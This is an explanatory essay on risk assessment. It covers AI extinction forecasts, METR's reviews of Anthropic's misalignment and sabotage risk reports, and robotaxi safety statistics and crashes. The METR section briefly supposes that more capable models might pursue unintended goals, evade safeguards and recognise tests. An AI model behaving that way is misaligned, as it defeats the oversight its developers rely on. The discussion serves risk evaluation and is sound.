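STA can take any value above 0 and up to 2. A value of 1 leaves the risk unchanged, a lower value reduces it and a higher one increases it. Assessors would estimate STA from the transparency of the AI system, the operators' competence and trust in the system, and the organisation's safety culture and training. Flehmig and colleagues don't specify how to combine these factors into one number.

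Flehmig and colleagues apply the idea to a system for fuelling ships with liquid hydrogen. An AI system predicts whether leaking hydrogen will reach a flammable concentration in 200 seconds, so that operators can act before an automatic emergency shutdown. One design has few safeguards, and the other adds a monitor for the AI system and a check on its input data. In the usual analysis, these additions count as improvements because they reduce the number of leaks the AI system misses. Flehmig and colleagues warn that the additions also complicate the operators' work and could increase the overall risk.

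Suppose the AI system warns of 90 per cent of leaks and the operators act in time on 90 per cent of the warnings. They then deal with 81 per cent of leaks before the emergency shutdown. If the additions allow the system to warn of 95 per cent of leaks but confuse the operators, so that they act in time on only 80 per cent of the warnings, they deal with 76 per cent of leaks. This example is invented, but it shows that the danger is possible and that an ordinary calculation can represent it without a multiplier, provided the analyst is realistic about the operators. Flehmig and colleagues accept that the traditional formula can include such effects, but think analysts may neglect them.

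The range from 0 to 2 is hard to justify. It means that poor cooperation can at most double the risk, while good cooperation could reduce it almost to nothing. If the probabilities already reflect operators' mistakes, multiplying by STA counts those mistakes twice. Flehmig and colleagues do not derive the range from accident data or assign STA a value in the hydrogen example, and they say that their case study is not enough for formal validation. For now, STA is more useful as a reminder to examine training and working practices than as a number.

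### Probabilities of extinction

The most disputed AI probabilities are estimates of the risk of human extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not act on these estimates. A forecaster could defend such an estimate with past cases, a theory, or a record of good forecasts, but Narayanan and Kapoor think all three fail.

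Insurers can estimate a driver's accident risk from the records of similar drivers. To estimate the risk of extinction caused by AI, people have suggested reference classes such as animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will develop a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

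A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Astronomers can estimate the chance of a catastrophic asteroid impact because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones. They can also estimate how much energy an impact would need to cause a global catastrophe. The future of AI depends on technological progress and on what governments do, and nobody has a comparable theory of either.

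That leaves the judgement of forecasters, who disagree widely. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for AI experts and "superforecasters", people with skill and training in predicting events such as political crises. The median AI expert gave a 3 per cent chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 per cent. A quarter of the experts said 12 per cent or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures very close to zero. Few participants changed their minds after months of argument. The estimates are now four years old, and AI has advanced a great deal since.

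Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that no track record could show which forecasters to trust about very rare events. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event, and another who also knows it but never gives a figure below 1 per cent. Under a common scoring rule, the first would need about a hundred million forecasts to have a 95 per cent chance of outscoring the second.

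The example overstates the difficulty of testing forecasts because its two forecasters predict different events, so luck affects their scores separately. If they predicted the same events, roughly a hundred thousand forecasts would be enough, and only about a thousand of those would be for events with a probability below 1 per cent. The zero-failure bound is an even simpler check. If a forecaster gives a 1 per cent chance to each of 300 independent events and none of them happens, the forecasts are probably too high. But skill at predicting bank failures or epidemics may not carry over to extinction by AI, and forecasts of extinction can't be tested on 300 cases. The lack of a reference class is therefore a better argument against these forecasts than the number of forecasts needed to test them.

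Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the published estimates are too high, because people who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to study it. The scoring rule also makes it safer to guess high, since it imposes an infinite penalty on a forecaster who gives zero probability to something that then happens. Narayanan and Kapoor leave aside the reasons forecasters might guess too low, because they think the burden of proof falls on those who want to restrict freedom. That is a political principle, and it doesn't make a low estimate more accurate.

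One reply is that governments cannot avoid probabilities by declining to state them. Suppose a safety rule would cost \$1 billion and halve the probability $p$ of a disaster costing \$1 trillion. On average, the rule is worth its cost if

$$0.5\,p \times \$1\text{ trillion} > \$1\text{ billion} \quad\text{or}\quad p > 0.002$$

A government that rejects the rule because it costs too much is acting as if the probability is below 0.2 per cent. If the government states that figure, critics can ask for its reasons or dispute the other figures in the calculation. They have less to argue with if it only calls the risk "speculative". The calculation also shows when a disagreement about the probability doesn't affect the decision. For example, forecasters who put it at 1 per cent and 10 per cent should both support this rule.

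Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree that people can give probabilities to unique events. They object to using unsupported probabilities to justify costly policies, and prefer policies that would help even if the risk is negligible. Yet they also say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, which is itself the kind of probability judgement they consider unreliable. A reader commented on their essay that, because the risk is uncertain, policies should also do well if it turns out to be high.

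People can still interpret the same number differently. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe at 15 per cent and called this techno-optimistic. Narayanan and Kapoor would call an estimate techno-optimistic only if it were about a thousand times lower.

### When risk is low because abilities are limited

AI companies also have to judge the risk from models they are using now, and they often do it in words rather than numbers. Anthropic's August report concludes that there is a low risk of catastrophe from misalignment, which means a model pursuing goals its developer did not intend. The report bases this conclusion on a series of claims, including that Anthropic's models are "unlikely" to have strong hidden capabilities and "very unlikely" to have severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed.

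Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this argument for METR in October. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review but removed nothing.

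It matters a great deal which part of the argument keeps the risk low. Let $m$ be the probability that a model is misaligned, $a$ the probability that such a model is able to cause a catastrophe, and $s$ the probability that it then tries and the safeguards fail. The probability of a catastrophe is

$$P = m \times a \times s$$

Suppose the evidence can show only that $m$ and $s$ are each at most 10 per cent, but the model is so limited that $a$ is 1 in 1,000. Then $P$ is at most 1 in 100,000. If the next model is more capable and $a$ rises to one half, the limit on $P$ rises 500-fold to 1 in 200, even though the evidence about alignment and safeguards is the same. A more capable model might also be better at evading safeguards and recognising tests.

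METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) gave the limited capabilities of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 as one reason for agreeing that they posed little risk. In May 2026, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. The model did so well on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy that they no longer showed its limits. METR explains that Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, and that it had counted one missing answer as a "no". Even if 16 randomly chosen employees all gave the same answer, about one in six of their colleagues could still disagree. METR based its conclusion on other evidence, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any important field.

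By June, METR's tests had also become too easy. METR (2026) gave a newer Anthropic model, Claude Mythos 5, 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that every public model METR had tested had failed, and METR could not use the results to set an upper limit on the model's abilities. Based on all the available evidence, METR still thought Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate advanced research projects lasting several weeks.

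In November METR published a further review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), this time with extensive access to Anthropic's private data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

A driverless car's record may lose its value if a software update happens to change something important. A judgement based on an AI model's limited abilities is more fragile, because developers are deliberately trying to remove those limits and may not know how quickly they will succeed. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks it is hard to say confidently how high the risk could be even a few months ahead, because AI systems that help to improve themselves might suddenly become far more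 capable. Cotra, who works at METR, wants outside evaluators to publish as much evidence as they can, so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions.

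## How does a statistical risk differ from a loss that people experience?

A statistical risk is the chance of harm, or the expected amount of it, for a stated population and amount of use. An experienced loss is harm that has happened to particular people, as they and others live through it. The AI catastrophes that METR and Anthropic try to assess have not happened, so they are statistical risks rather than experienced losses.

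Suppose each of 10,000 driverless cars has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing someone this year. The expected loss is one death, but there is about a 37 per cent chance that nobody dies, a 37 per cent chance of exactly one death, and a 26 per cent chance of more. Nobody experiences a ten-thousandth of a death. If one person dies, the family loses a whole person, and the loss would be no smaller if the risk had been one in a million. Everyone else on the same streets faced the risk too but loses nothing.

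A risk can exist for a year without causing a death, just as a drunk driver can drive dangerously and get home unharmed. Most people's experience is too short to reveal a rare danger. Someone who drives 10,000 miles a year for 50 years covers 500,000 miles. If drivers die once per 100 million miles, this person has about a 0.5 per cent chance of dying at the wheel. If the death rate is ten times as high, the chance is about 5 per cent. At either rate, at least 95 in 100 such drivers would survive, and they couldn't tell from their own experience which rate was true.

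Losses that a safer car prevents are even harder to notice, because the people who would otherwise have been hit don't know it. Waymo can estimate how many people its cars have spared from injury, but nobody can identify which people they are.

### What one accident can show

An accident is evidence about a risk, but one accident rarely settles how large the risk is. Suppose an assessor considers two possible accident rates for a new car, one per 100 million miles and one per million miles, and gives the lower rate odds of 99 to 1. The car then has at least one accident in its first million miles. The chance of this was about 1 per cent at the lower rate and 63 per cent at the higher one. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of the lower rate is now

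$$\frac{0.99\,(1-e^{-0.01})}{0.99\,(1-e^{-0.01}) + 0.01\,(1-e^{-1})} \approx 0.61$$

The lower rate is still more likely than not, even after the accident. But the expected accident rate, averaged over both possibilities, has risen from about 2 to about 40 per 100 million miles. A passenger could reasonably refuse to get in while still thinking the car is probably safe.

A million miles without an accident would have raised the assessor's confidence in the lower rate only from 99 to 99.6 per cent. Two or more accidents would have cut it to about 2 per cent.

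The same accident would affect the assessor's confidence differently after a longer record. If the car has exactly one accident in its first 10 million miles, confidence in the lower rate rises above 99.99 per cent, because a car with the higher rate would have had about ten. That confidence also depends on which rates the assessor considers. A rate of one per 10 million miles would fit the record better than either of the other two.

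In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian. Koopman and Widen (2024) point out in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* that this happened well before a death would be expected at human drivers' fatality rate. The death was a good reason to suspect that testing was more dangerous than ordinary driving, although one death couldn't show how much more dangerous.

### Learning about rare harms from numbers or from life

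People can learn about a risk by reading the odds or by experiencing the outcomes, and the two can lead to different choices. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, tested this with 100 students in Haifa and six choices between gambles. In one choice, the students could lose 3 points for certain or take a 10 per cent chance of losing 32. Each point was worth two cents, and the certain loss was slightly better on average.

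Half the students read these odds. The others saw two unlabelled buttons, and each click showed one random outcome. They could click as often as they liked before making a single choice for real money. Of the students who read the odds, 64 per cent took the certain loss, compared with 28 per cent of those who clicked. Across all six problems, the groups differed by an average of 36 percentage points. The students who read the odds chose as if rare outcomes were more likely than they really were, while those who clicked chose as if rare outcomes were less likely.

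The students who clicked typically stopped after about 15 clicks, or seven per button. An outcome with a 10 per cent chance has a 48 per cent chance of not appearing in seven draws. On average, 78 per cent of students saw the rare outcome less often than its true odds implied. In the problem with the 32-point loss, all 12 students who saw that loss less often than expected took the gamble, compared with six of the 13 who saw it as often as expected or more. Students also gave more weight to recent draws. The second half of a student's draws predicted 75 per cent of the final choices, while the first half predicted 59 per cent.

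Later studies confirm the difference, but it is usually smaller. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) combined more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people. The average difference was 9.7 percentage points. It was about 20 points when one option was safe, and it almost disappeared when both were risky. In 36 per cent of the trials where people chose when to stop sampling, they had not seen every possible outcome. Some of the difference remained even when people had seen outcomes in proportion to their actual probabilities.

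Experience can make people overrate rare events as well as underrate them. *Is There a Description–Experience Gap in Choices* (Tiede, Gaissmaier and Pachur, 2025) discusses analyses, based on the outcomes each person saw, in which people gave rare outcomes too much weight whether they had read about them or experienced them, and more so after experience. People seem to neglect a rare danger mainly because they haven't experienced it, and may overreact once they have.

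Tiede and colleagues ran two experiments in which people chose between one option they had read about and one they had sampled. People weighted the outcomes of both options in the same way. Someone who compares years of their own driving with a robotaxi they have only read about faces a similar choice, so the difference found in the earlier experiments may not apply to them.

The experiments also used small sums of money and "rare" events with probabilities between 2.5 and 20 per cent, which are far more common than a fatal crash on any one trip. Hertwig and Wulff (2021), in *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk*, discuss more realistic risks, such as the seizures that the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella causes in at least 2 of every 10,000 children. A doctor would have to give 3,466 vaccinations to have an even chance of seeing a seizure, and about 23,000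 for a 99 per cent chance. A doctor who relies on experience may worry too little about the seizures, and parents who read about them may worry too much.

Nearly 800,000 people live in the danger zone around Mount Vesuvius, which last erupted in 1944. Hertwig and Wulff suggest that long quiet periods help explain why residents ignore warnings. They illustrate this with the formula that Littlewood and Strigini applied to a company's run of successful projects. After 20 years without an eruption, the formula gives a near-certain probability that tomorrow will be quiet, but only about an even chance of another 20 quiet years.

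Experiencing harm can make people more cautious for a while. Hertwig and Wulff describe a study in which young drivers made fewer rapid starts, hard stops and sharp turns after a severe collision. Their risky driving increased again in the third month, though not to its old level. The danger on the road had probably changed much less than their behaviour.

### Victims with names

People may also care more about a harm when they know who will suffer it. In *The Life You Save May Be Your Own* (1968), the economist Thomas Schelling predicted that many people would send small donations to a six-year-old girl who needed an expensive operation to live until Christmas. He thought few would be moved by a report that hospitals were getting worse for lack of tax money and that slightly more patients would die.

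Learning who a victim is usually means learning other things, such as their age, so it is hard to tell whether people are responding to the victim being identified or to those details. Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, ran a laboratory experiment in which people could compensate others who lost money, but learned nothing personal about them. People were more willing to compensate the losers when a draw had already determined who they were than when the draw was still to come.

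*Sympathy and callousness* (2007), by the same two researchers and the psychologist Paul Slovic, compared donations for one girl facing hunger with donations for millions of people described by statistics. The girl received more. Encouraging people to think analytically reduced their donations to her but did not increase their donations to the others.

Maier and colleagues repeated the study behind this well-known result and found no support for it. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in a database of replications, lists the effect as zero, with a 95 per cent interval that extends to only 0.3 per cent of the variation in the results. Lee and Feeley had earlier combined 41 results from 22 experiments and found a correlation of just 0.05 between identifying a victim and helping. When Maier and colleagues corrected for the tendency to publish positive results, that correlation fell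 to 0.002.

Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov reported in 2005 that a name and picture increased help for a single sick child more than for a group of eight. This result also failed to replicate when other researchers asked 1,835 Americans how much of an imaginary \$5 they would give. Neither the pictures nor the number of children made a difference.

Neither replication repeated the 2003 experiment, and small gifts to a charity are a poor test of how people react to a fatal crash. But these experiments are no longer proof that the public will always care more about one victim than about a death rate.

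### What net risk leaves out

Koopman and Widen think it is a mistake to judge driverless cars by a death rate alone, regardless of how people react to risk. They object to relying on net risk, which is the total expected harm, whoever bears it and however it comes about. They agree that driverless cars should have a lower net risk than human drivers, but they don't think that is enough.

A fall in total deaths can hide a shift of harm from one group to another. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman imagines a country where robotaxi passengers never die but three times as many pedestrians do. In 2022, 7,522 of the roughly 40,000 people killed on American roads were pedestrians. If that number tripled to about 22,600 and no one else died, total deaths would fall by more than 17,000, but about 15,000 more pedestrians would die. Robotaxis would protect people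 who could afford them while putting those who couldn't at greater risk.

*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) notes that San Francisco's fire department reported 74 incidents involving robotaxis, 11 of them in or near the Tenderloin, a small, disadvantaged district. But the Tenderloin is also one of the busiest places in the country for emergency calls, so the concentration may reflect where fire engines go. The count alone can't show that robotaxis behaved worse there.

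A net comparison can also credit self-driving software with safety that comes from the car's other features. Suppose a new car is safer than the average car because it has automatic emergency braking, but it crashes more often when its self-driving feature is on. Even with the feature on, it may crash less often than the average car, because the average includes many older cars without the braking system. Koopman and Widen call this a risk subsidy. They cite an analysis by Goodall which found that early users of one automation feature had an estimated 11 per cent more crashes with it on than off, after adjustment, although their cars were still much safer than the national fleet.

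Koopman and Widen base their argument about negligence on the law. A court that tries a driver for running a red light and killing someone doesn't offset the death against lives the driver has saved. They write that someone who saves 1,000 lives "does not get a coupon for one free homicide". They want the same standard for a computer driver, with the manufacturer held responsible.

This is a good argument about liability, but it doesn't settle whether the cars should be on the road. A court can make a company pay for a negligent crash while a regulator lets the fleet keep operating because it prevents many other crashes. Similarly, a patient can sue over a careless operation without calling for an end to surgery.

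Regulators sometimes act on particular faults without calculating net risk. NHTSA recalled an automated driving system that was programmed to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 miles per hour. Koopman and Widen say that the agency's decisions have not historically considered a vehicle's net risk. This approach finds faults that engineers can repair, but it can miss a danger spread over many ordinary mistakes. Koopman gives the example of a city where every car drives as well as an average 18-year-old. There might be no single defect to recall, so only a crash rate would show whether the roads had become more dangerous than they are now.

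Koopman therefore wants several minimum standards, including a net risk no worse than that of human drivers, no substantial increase in risk for any identifiable group, and no driving for which a person could lose their licence. None of these standards would require perfection, but a car would have to meet all of them, and better performance on one would not make up for failing another.

### The Cruise crash

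A crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 led Cruise to suspend its operations. In *Statistically Safer Does Not Really Matter for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman breaks the crash down into five failures. A pedestrian was crossing against the signal in a crosswalk, and the robotaxi accelerated towards the crossing because its software predicted the pedestrian would be gone by the time the car arrived. A human driver in the next lane made the same mistake and hit the pedestrian first.

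The collision threw the pedestrian into the robotaxi's path. The robotaxi's sensors had detected the first impact, but the car didn't react until the pedestrian was in its lane. It had time to stop completely, but only if it reacted faster than an alert person could. It hit the pedestrian at nearly full speed and then stopped. As far as Koopman could tell, a passer-by called the emergency services, and neither the car nor Cruise's support staff did.

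After the stop, the software lost track of the pedestrian, who was trapped under the car. The car then started to pull over, dragging the pedestrian down the street. Koopman thinks people would find this part hardest to forgive, because any reasonable driver would have remembered hitting someone and felt that something was under the wheels.

Koopman predicts that, for the foreseeable future, people will judge robotaxis by asking after each bad crash whether they would have avoided it themselves. Koopman acknowledges that people overrate their own driving and that it is easier to see how to avoid a crash after it has happened, but still expects them to judge robotaxis this way and to give companies little credit for crashes that didn't happen.

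Cruise's fate is weaker evidence for this prediction than it seems, because much of the news coverage was about the company's failure to be open about the dragging. It is hard to know how the public would have reacted if Cruise had disclosed everything immediately. Cruise also claimed that its cars crashed much less often than human ride-hail drivers, but they had driven far too few miles to show how often they would kill someone.

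The way the crash happened was still important evidence. If one human driver forgets about a person under the car, we learn little about other drivers. But other robotaxis running the same software could make the same mistake whenever they hit someone who ended up underneath. A crash count would include this as one injury crash, much like a minor collision at a junction, while an engineer who read the details could find a dangerous fault and fix it before the same thing happened again.

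### When judging by single cases costs lives

Supporters of early deployment reply that reacting to terrible crashes can kill more people than it saves. RAND made this argument for a whole country by comparing early and late sales of driverless cars, and a smaller example illustrates it. Suppose a fleet has driven enough miles to establish that its death rate is half that of human drivers. It drives a billion miles a year and kills five people, where human drivers would kill ten.

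After one horrifying crash, the city bans the fleet for a year while the company repairs a fault. If people drive the same miles themselves, about five more people will die than without the ban. Their families will blame other drivers or bad luck, and nobody will connect the deaths with the ban.

A one-week pause would cause only about 0.1 additional deaths on average. If the repair then prevented one death a year, it would offset that increase in about five weeks. So the length of the pause matters a great deal, and a regulator who can get a fault repaired quickly may be able to respond to a single case without raising the overall death rate.

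The argument for keeping the cars on the road is much weaker when nobody knows their accident rate. In the earlier example, an accident in the first million miles raised the expected rate to about 40 per 100 million miles. If those accidents are fatal, that rate is dozens of times the American death rate, and stopping the cars is likely to save lives. Cruise's situation was closer to this example than to that of the well-tested fleet. Koopman and Widen wrote that robotaxi companies were then claiming perhaps one to three million miles each, while Americans drove about 74 million miles for each death.

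Koopman says people might become more forgiving if companies can show beyond reasonable doubt that their cars are ten or a hundred times safer than human drivers, but thinks the outcome will probably depend more on how the worst crashes look in the news. In Koopman's most extreme example, annual road deaths fall from 40,000 to 40, but all 40 people die in horrific crashes that no human driver would have caused. Koopman says some people might accept this, but doesn't expect it to happen. Banning those cars would lead to nearly 40,000 more deaths a year, which is hard to justify by how the other 40 people die.

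The decision is harder when the new system kills a different group of people. In Koopman's other thought experiment, driverless cars reduce annual deaths from 40,000 to 10,000, but all 10,000 are children in school crossings, killed by cars that were speeding and had just run a red light. Koopman guesses that the public would reject this, and finds it hard to believe that such an increase in children's deaths could be acceptable. The obvious answer is to make the cars stop at red lights, which would save the children and keep the other benefits. If the cars couldn't be fixed, banning them would result in 30,000 more deaths a year, some of them children.

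Koopman accepts that meeting the other standards may mean saving fewer lives at first. But he rejects settling such cases by giving each kind of death a weight, such as counting a pedestrian's death as twice as bad as a passenger's. He argues that a single weighted total can let one group's safety concerns override another's. A fixed limit on pedestrian deaths avoids that, but it still involves a trade-off. If a regulator rejects a car that would save 1,000 passengers because it would kill 100 more pedestrians, the regulator has implicitly given those 100 deaths more weight than the 1,000.

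## Can risk numbers be converted into social or cognitive values?

Value conversion turns a risk number into another quantity, such as money, social weight or felt importance, because a probability alone doesn't measure how much the risk matters. For example, a scratched bumper and a child's death could each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening. The conversion makes the weights behind a safety decision explicit, such as how much more a pedestrian's death counts than a passenger's.

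Most versions of the proposal fit one formula. If scenario $i$ has probability $p_i$ and harm $x_i$, the converted value is

$$V = \sum_i \pi(p_i)\,v(x_i)$$

where $v$ is the value someone puts on the harm, and $\pi$ adjusts the probability to reflect how people respond to it. If $v$ simply counts deaths and $\pi$ changes nothing, $V$ is the ordinary expected loss. Social versions change $v$, for example by counting some deaths more heavily than others. Cognitive versions take $v$, $\pi$ or both from research on how people perceive risk.

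### Converting deaths into money

Governments most often convert risk into money, using the value of a statistical life. This is the total a group of people would pay for small reductions in their individual risks that together prevent one death on average. If 100,000 people would each pay \$100 to cut their chance of dying this year by 1 in 100,000, the value is \$10 million. This figure is not the price of any particular person's life.

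Goodall's *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2020) proposes converting a driverless car's risks into dollars. It cites the \$9.4 million per death that the US Department of Transportation recommended in 2015, a figure the department had raised to \$13.2 million by 2023. In one of Goodall's examples, a car behind a truck could move into the left lane to see the traffic light better, but there is a small risk that its sensors have missed a vehicle in its blind spot. A 2015 patent by Teller and Lombrozo contains a similar risk analysis. If moving over has a one in a billion chance of killing someone, the expected cost at \$9.4 million per death is about one cent, and the car should move if the better view is worth more than that.

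Engineers can compare a death with a delay or a repair bill by putting a price on each, but someone still has to decide what to count. The "J-value", described by Social Science Space, weighs the cost of a safety measure against the life expectancy it adds. Under this method, saving someone with 60 years left to live counts for much more than saving someone with ten, whereas the two count equally if every death prevented has the same price.

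For AI systems in general, *CENTRY* (2026) starts from expected loss and sets a "budget" for each part of the risk, which is the most that part may contribute. But its method does not measure the losses or the probabilities directly, and people in each field still have to choose a scale of harm and decide what budget is acceptable, so a hospital and a bank could use the same formula and get numbers that aren't comparable.

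### Chosen and imposed risks

Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer, tried to infer the weights from society's past behaviour. *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969) argues that society had arrived at acceptable balances of benefit and cost by trial and error. If so, accident statistics should show how much risk people accept for a given benefit. Starr concluded that the public accepts voluntary risks about 1,000 times as great as involuntary ones, and that acceptable risk rises roughly with the cube of the benefit.

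Using these results as weights would drastically change how driverless cars are judged, because passengers choose the risk and pedestrians don't. If an imposed death counts 1,000 times as much as a chosen one, a car that saved 900 passengers and killed one more pedestrian would count as doing more harm than good.

Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, repeated Starr's analysis with the same data and got very different results. In their best fits, acceptable risk rose with benefit to the power of 1.8 for voluntary activities and about 6 for involuntary ones. The involuntary fit used just three points, because they dropped natural hazards, which have no benefit and which Starr had therefore placed arbitrarily on the graph. Doubling the benefit makes eight times as much risk acceptable under Starr's cubic rule, but about 3.5 times as much for voluntary risks and 64 times as much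 for involuntary ones under the new fits. The two fitted curves also cross, so no single factor separates voluntary from involuntary risk.

Part of Starr's evidence for the cubic rule was that miners in more dangerous jobs earned more. But miners are paid mostly for their work and only partly for the danger. When Otway and Cohen subtracted \$2 an hour as the basic wage, the relationship between danger and pay became almost a straight line. Starr's estimates of benefit were just as uncertain. He valued electricity at about \$1,000 per person, while another reasonable method gave at most about \$100. *Studies on quantitative risk acceptance criteria and comparative risks* found the same difficulty with any risk limit that rises with benefit, because it is hard to say exactly how beneficial each technology is.

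Otway and Cohen thought that choice and control matter to people, but they objected to the numbers and to the assumption that past behaviour reveals what people want now. People made those past choices with imperfect information, and often for reasons unrelated to safety. As incomes rose, for example, more people could afford cars, so the growth of driving doesn't show that they had judged its risk acceptable. Otway and Cohen also complained that others cited Starr's results without the caveats he had attached.

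Later researchers extended the idea to other features of a risk. Litai (1980) did so in a Massachusetts Institute of Technology thesis, *A risk comparison methodology for the assessment of acceptable risk*. One of Litai's supervisors was Norman Rasmussen, who had led the Reactor Safety Study. Litai and colleagues used conversion factors for how many times more risk people accept when a risk has one feature rather than its opposite, such as being familiar rather than unfamiliar.

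Suppose, for illustration, that the factors were 100 for an imposed risk and 10 for an unfamiliar one. A pedestrian killed by a new kind of driverless car would then count as $100 \times 10 = 1{,}000$ deaths from a familiar risk that people had chosen. Multiplying assumes that people react to the two features separately. If they dislike unfamiliar risks partly because they had no say in them, the method counts the same objection twice. Errors also multiply, so if each of three factors could be off threefold, their product could be off 27-fold.

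Wolski, Dembsey and Meacham (2000), in *Accommodating perceptions of risk in performance-based building fire safety code development*, suggested a more modest use. They would sort buildings into classes such as low, medium and high risk, and give each class an adjustment factor that engineers apply like an ordinary safety factor. The factor only has to make designers more careful where people are more concerned, so nobody has to believe that one death is exactly 1,000 times as bad as another.

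Some features of a risk, such as whether humans caused it, may not deserve a weight at all. People often worry more about harm caused by humans than about natural disasters, but Murphy and Gardoni argue that there are principled grounds for judging both by the same general thresholds. A drowning is the same loss of life whether a failed dam or a storm causes it. The dam's owner may be to blame, but a court can deal with that separately.

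### Many deaths at once

Another social weight gives extra importance to accidents that kill many people together. If accidents that kill $N$ people happen $f$ times a year, the weighted total is

$$V = \sum f\,N^{\alpha}$$

When $\alpha$ is 1, this is the expected number of deaths. A higher $\alpha$ makes large accidents count for more. One hundred accidents a year that each kill one person give a total of $100 \times 1^\alpha = 100$, whatever $\alpha$ is. One accident a year that kills 100 people gives $100^\alpha$, which is 100 if $\alpha$ is 1, about 250 if $\alpha$ is 1.2 and 10,000 if $\alpha$ is 2. Both cases involve 100 deaths a year, so any difference between the totals comes from the exponent. Dutch limits for hazardous plants have used an exponent of 2, so that an accident killing ten times as many people has to be a hundred times rarer.

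Such a weight is reasonable in part because a disaster can overwhelm hospitals or destroy a whole community, which separate accidents rarely do. But estimating those harms directly would be clearer than hiding them in an exponent. Most early deaths don't happen in disasters, and Linnerooth-Bayer, in *The Social Mismanagement of Risk?*, considers the complaint that officials already overreact to unlikely but dramatic dangers such as nuclear accidents, and do too little about cars, diet and smoking.

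The exponent can also conflict with fairness. Suppose two workers have a dangerous job, and either one of them takes a 20 per cent chance of dying or each takes an independent 10 per cent chance. The expected number of deaths is 0.2 either way. With $\alpha = 2$, giving all the risk to one worker scores 0.2. Sharing it scores $0.18 \times 1 + 0.01 \times 4 = 0.22$, because both might die. The formula therefore rates sharing the risk as worse, although most people would probably think it fairer.

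Software makes it hard to say what counts as one accident. If a faulty update causes 100 driverless cars in different cities to kill one person each on the same day, police would record 100 accidents, but an engineer might call it one failure. At $\alpha = 2$, the total is 100 if the deaths are counted as 100 accidents and 10,000 if they are counted as one.

A high exponent also makes the result depend on the largest accidents, about which the least is known. If deaths followed the power law that Sornette and colleagues fitted to nuclear losses, each tenfold range of death tolls would contribute about twice as much to the total as the range below it when $\alpha$ is 1, and about 20 times as much when $\alpha$ is 2. When $\alpha$ is 2, nearly all of the total would come from accidents larger than any on record.

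### Dread and tiny probabilities

In the 1970s, the psychologist Paul Slovic and colleagues asked people to rate the risks of 30 activities and technologies for qualities such as how familiar, controllable and deadly they were. Two dimensions, which they called dread and unfamiliarity, accounted for most of the differences. Members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of the 30, while experts ranked it 20th. When other researchers repeated the 1978 survey almost 40 years later, the order had hardly changed, but dread had become more important.

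Driverless cars have several features that the National Academies' *Understanding Hazards and Risks* lists as raising public concern. They are new, most people don't understand how they work, passengers can't control them and every bad crash gets media attention. *Acceptable Risk of Self-Driving Vehicles* measured this concern in China and South Korea and found that people required self-driving vehicles to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones.

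A city could treat that answer as a weight and count each death caused by a driverless car as four. If a fleet killed five people a year where human drivers would kill ten, the city would count 20 deaths against 10 and ban the fleet, and five more people would die each year. But when the researchers described a self-driving and a human-driven vehicle as equally safe, people were less willing to accept the risk of the self-driving one because they trusted it less, rather than because it aroused more negative feelings. If their distrust is partly doubt about the stated accident rate, that doubt belongs in the probability estimate, and an assessor who has already included it there counts it twice by also multiplying deaths by four. The weight should also shrink if a long record makes people trust the cars more.

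Prospect theory, developed by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, includes a formula for $\pi$. In their 1992 version, the decision weight of a loss with probability $p$ is

$$\pi(p) = \frac{p^{\gamma}}{\big(p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma}\big)^{1/\gamma}} \qquad \text{with } \gamma = 0.69$$

The formula raises small probabilities and lowers large ones. A 1 per cent chance gets a weight of about 4 per cent, and a 90 per cent chance gets about 77 per cent. For one in a million, the bottom of the fraction is almost exactly 1, so

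$$\pi(10^{-6}) \approx (10^{-6})^{0.69} = 10^{-4.14} \approx 0.00007$$

The weight is about 7 in 100,000, or 72 times the actual probability. Cutting a tiny risk tenfold reduces its weight only about fivefold, which might help explain why people are unimpressed when a company makes a very safe system even safer.

However, Tversky and Kahneman estimated the 0.69 from 25 students' choices between gambles with probabilities from 1 to 99 per cent. One in a million is 10,000 times smaller than the lowest probability they tested. They had also written in 1979 that people sometimes ignore very unlikely events, in which case the weight would be zero. Weber (2006) notes that people also tend to neglect a rare danger until it happens and then overreact. The weight people give to a robotaxi crash might therefore be well below the true probability in an ordinary week and far above it in the week after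 a death.

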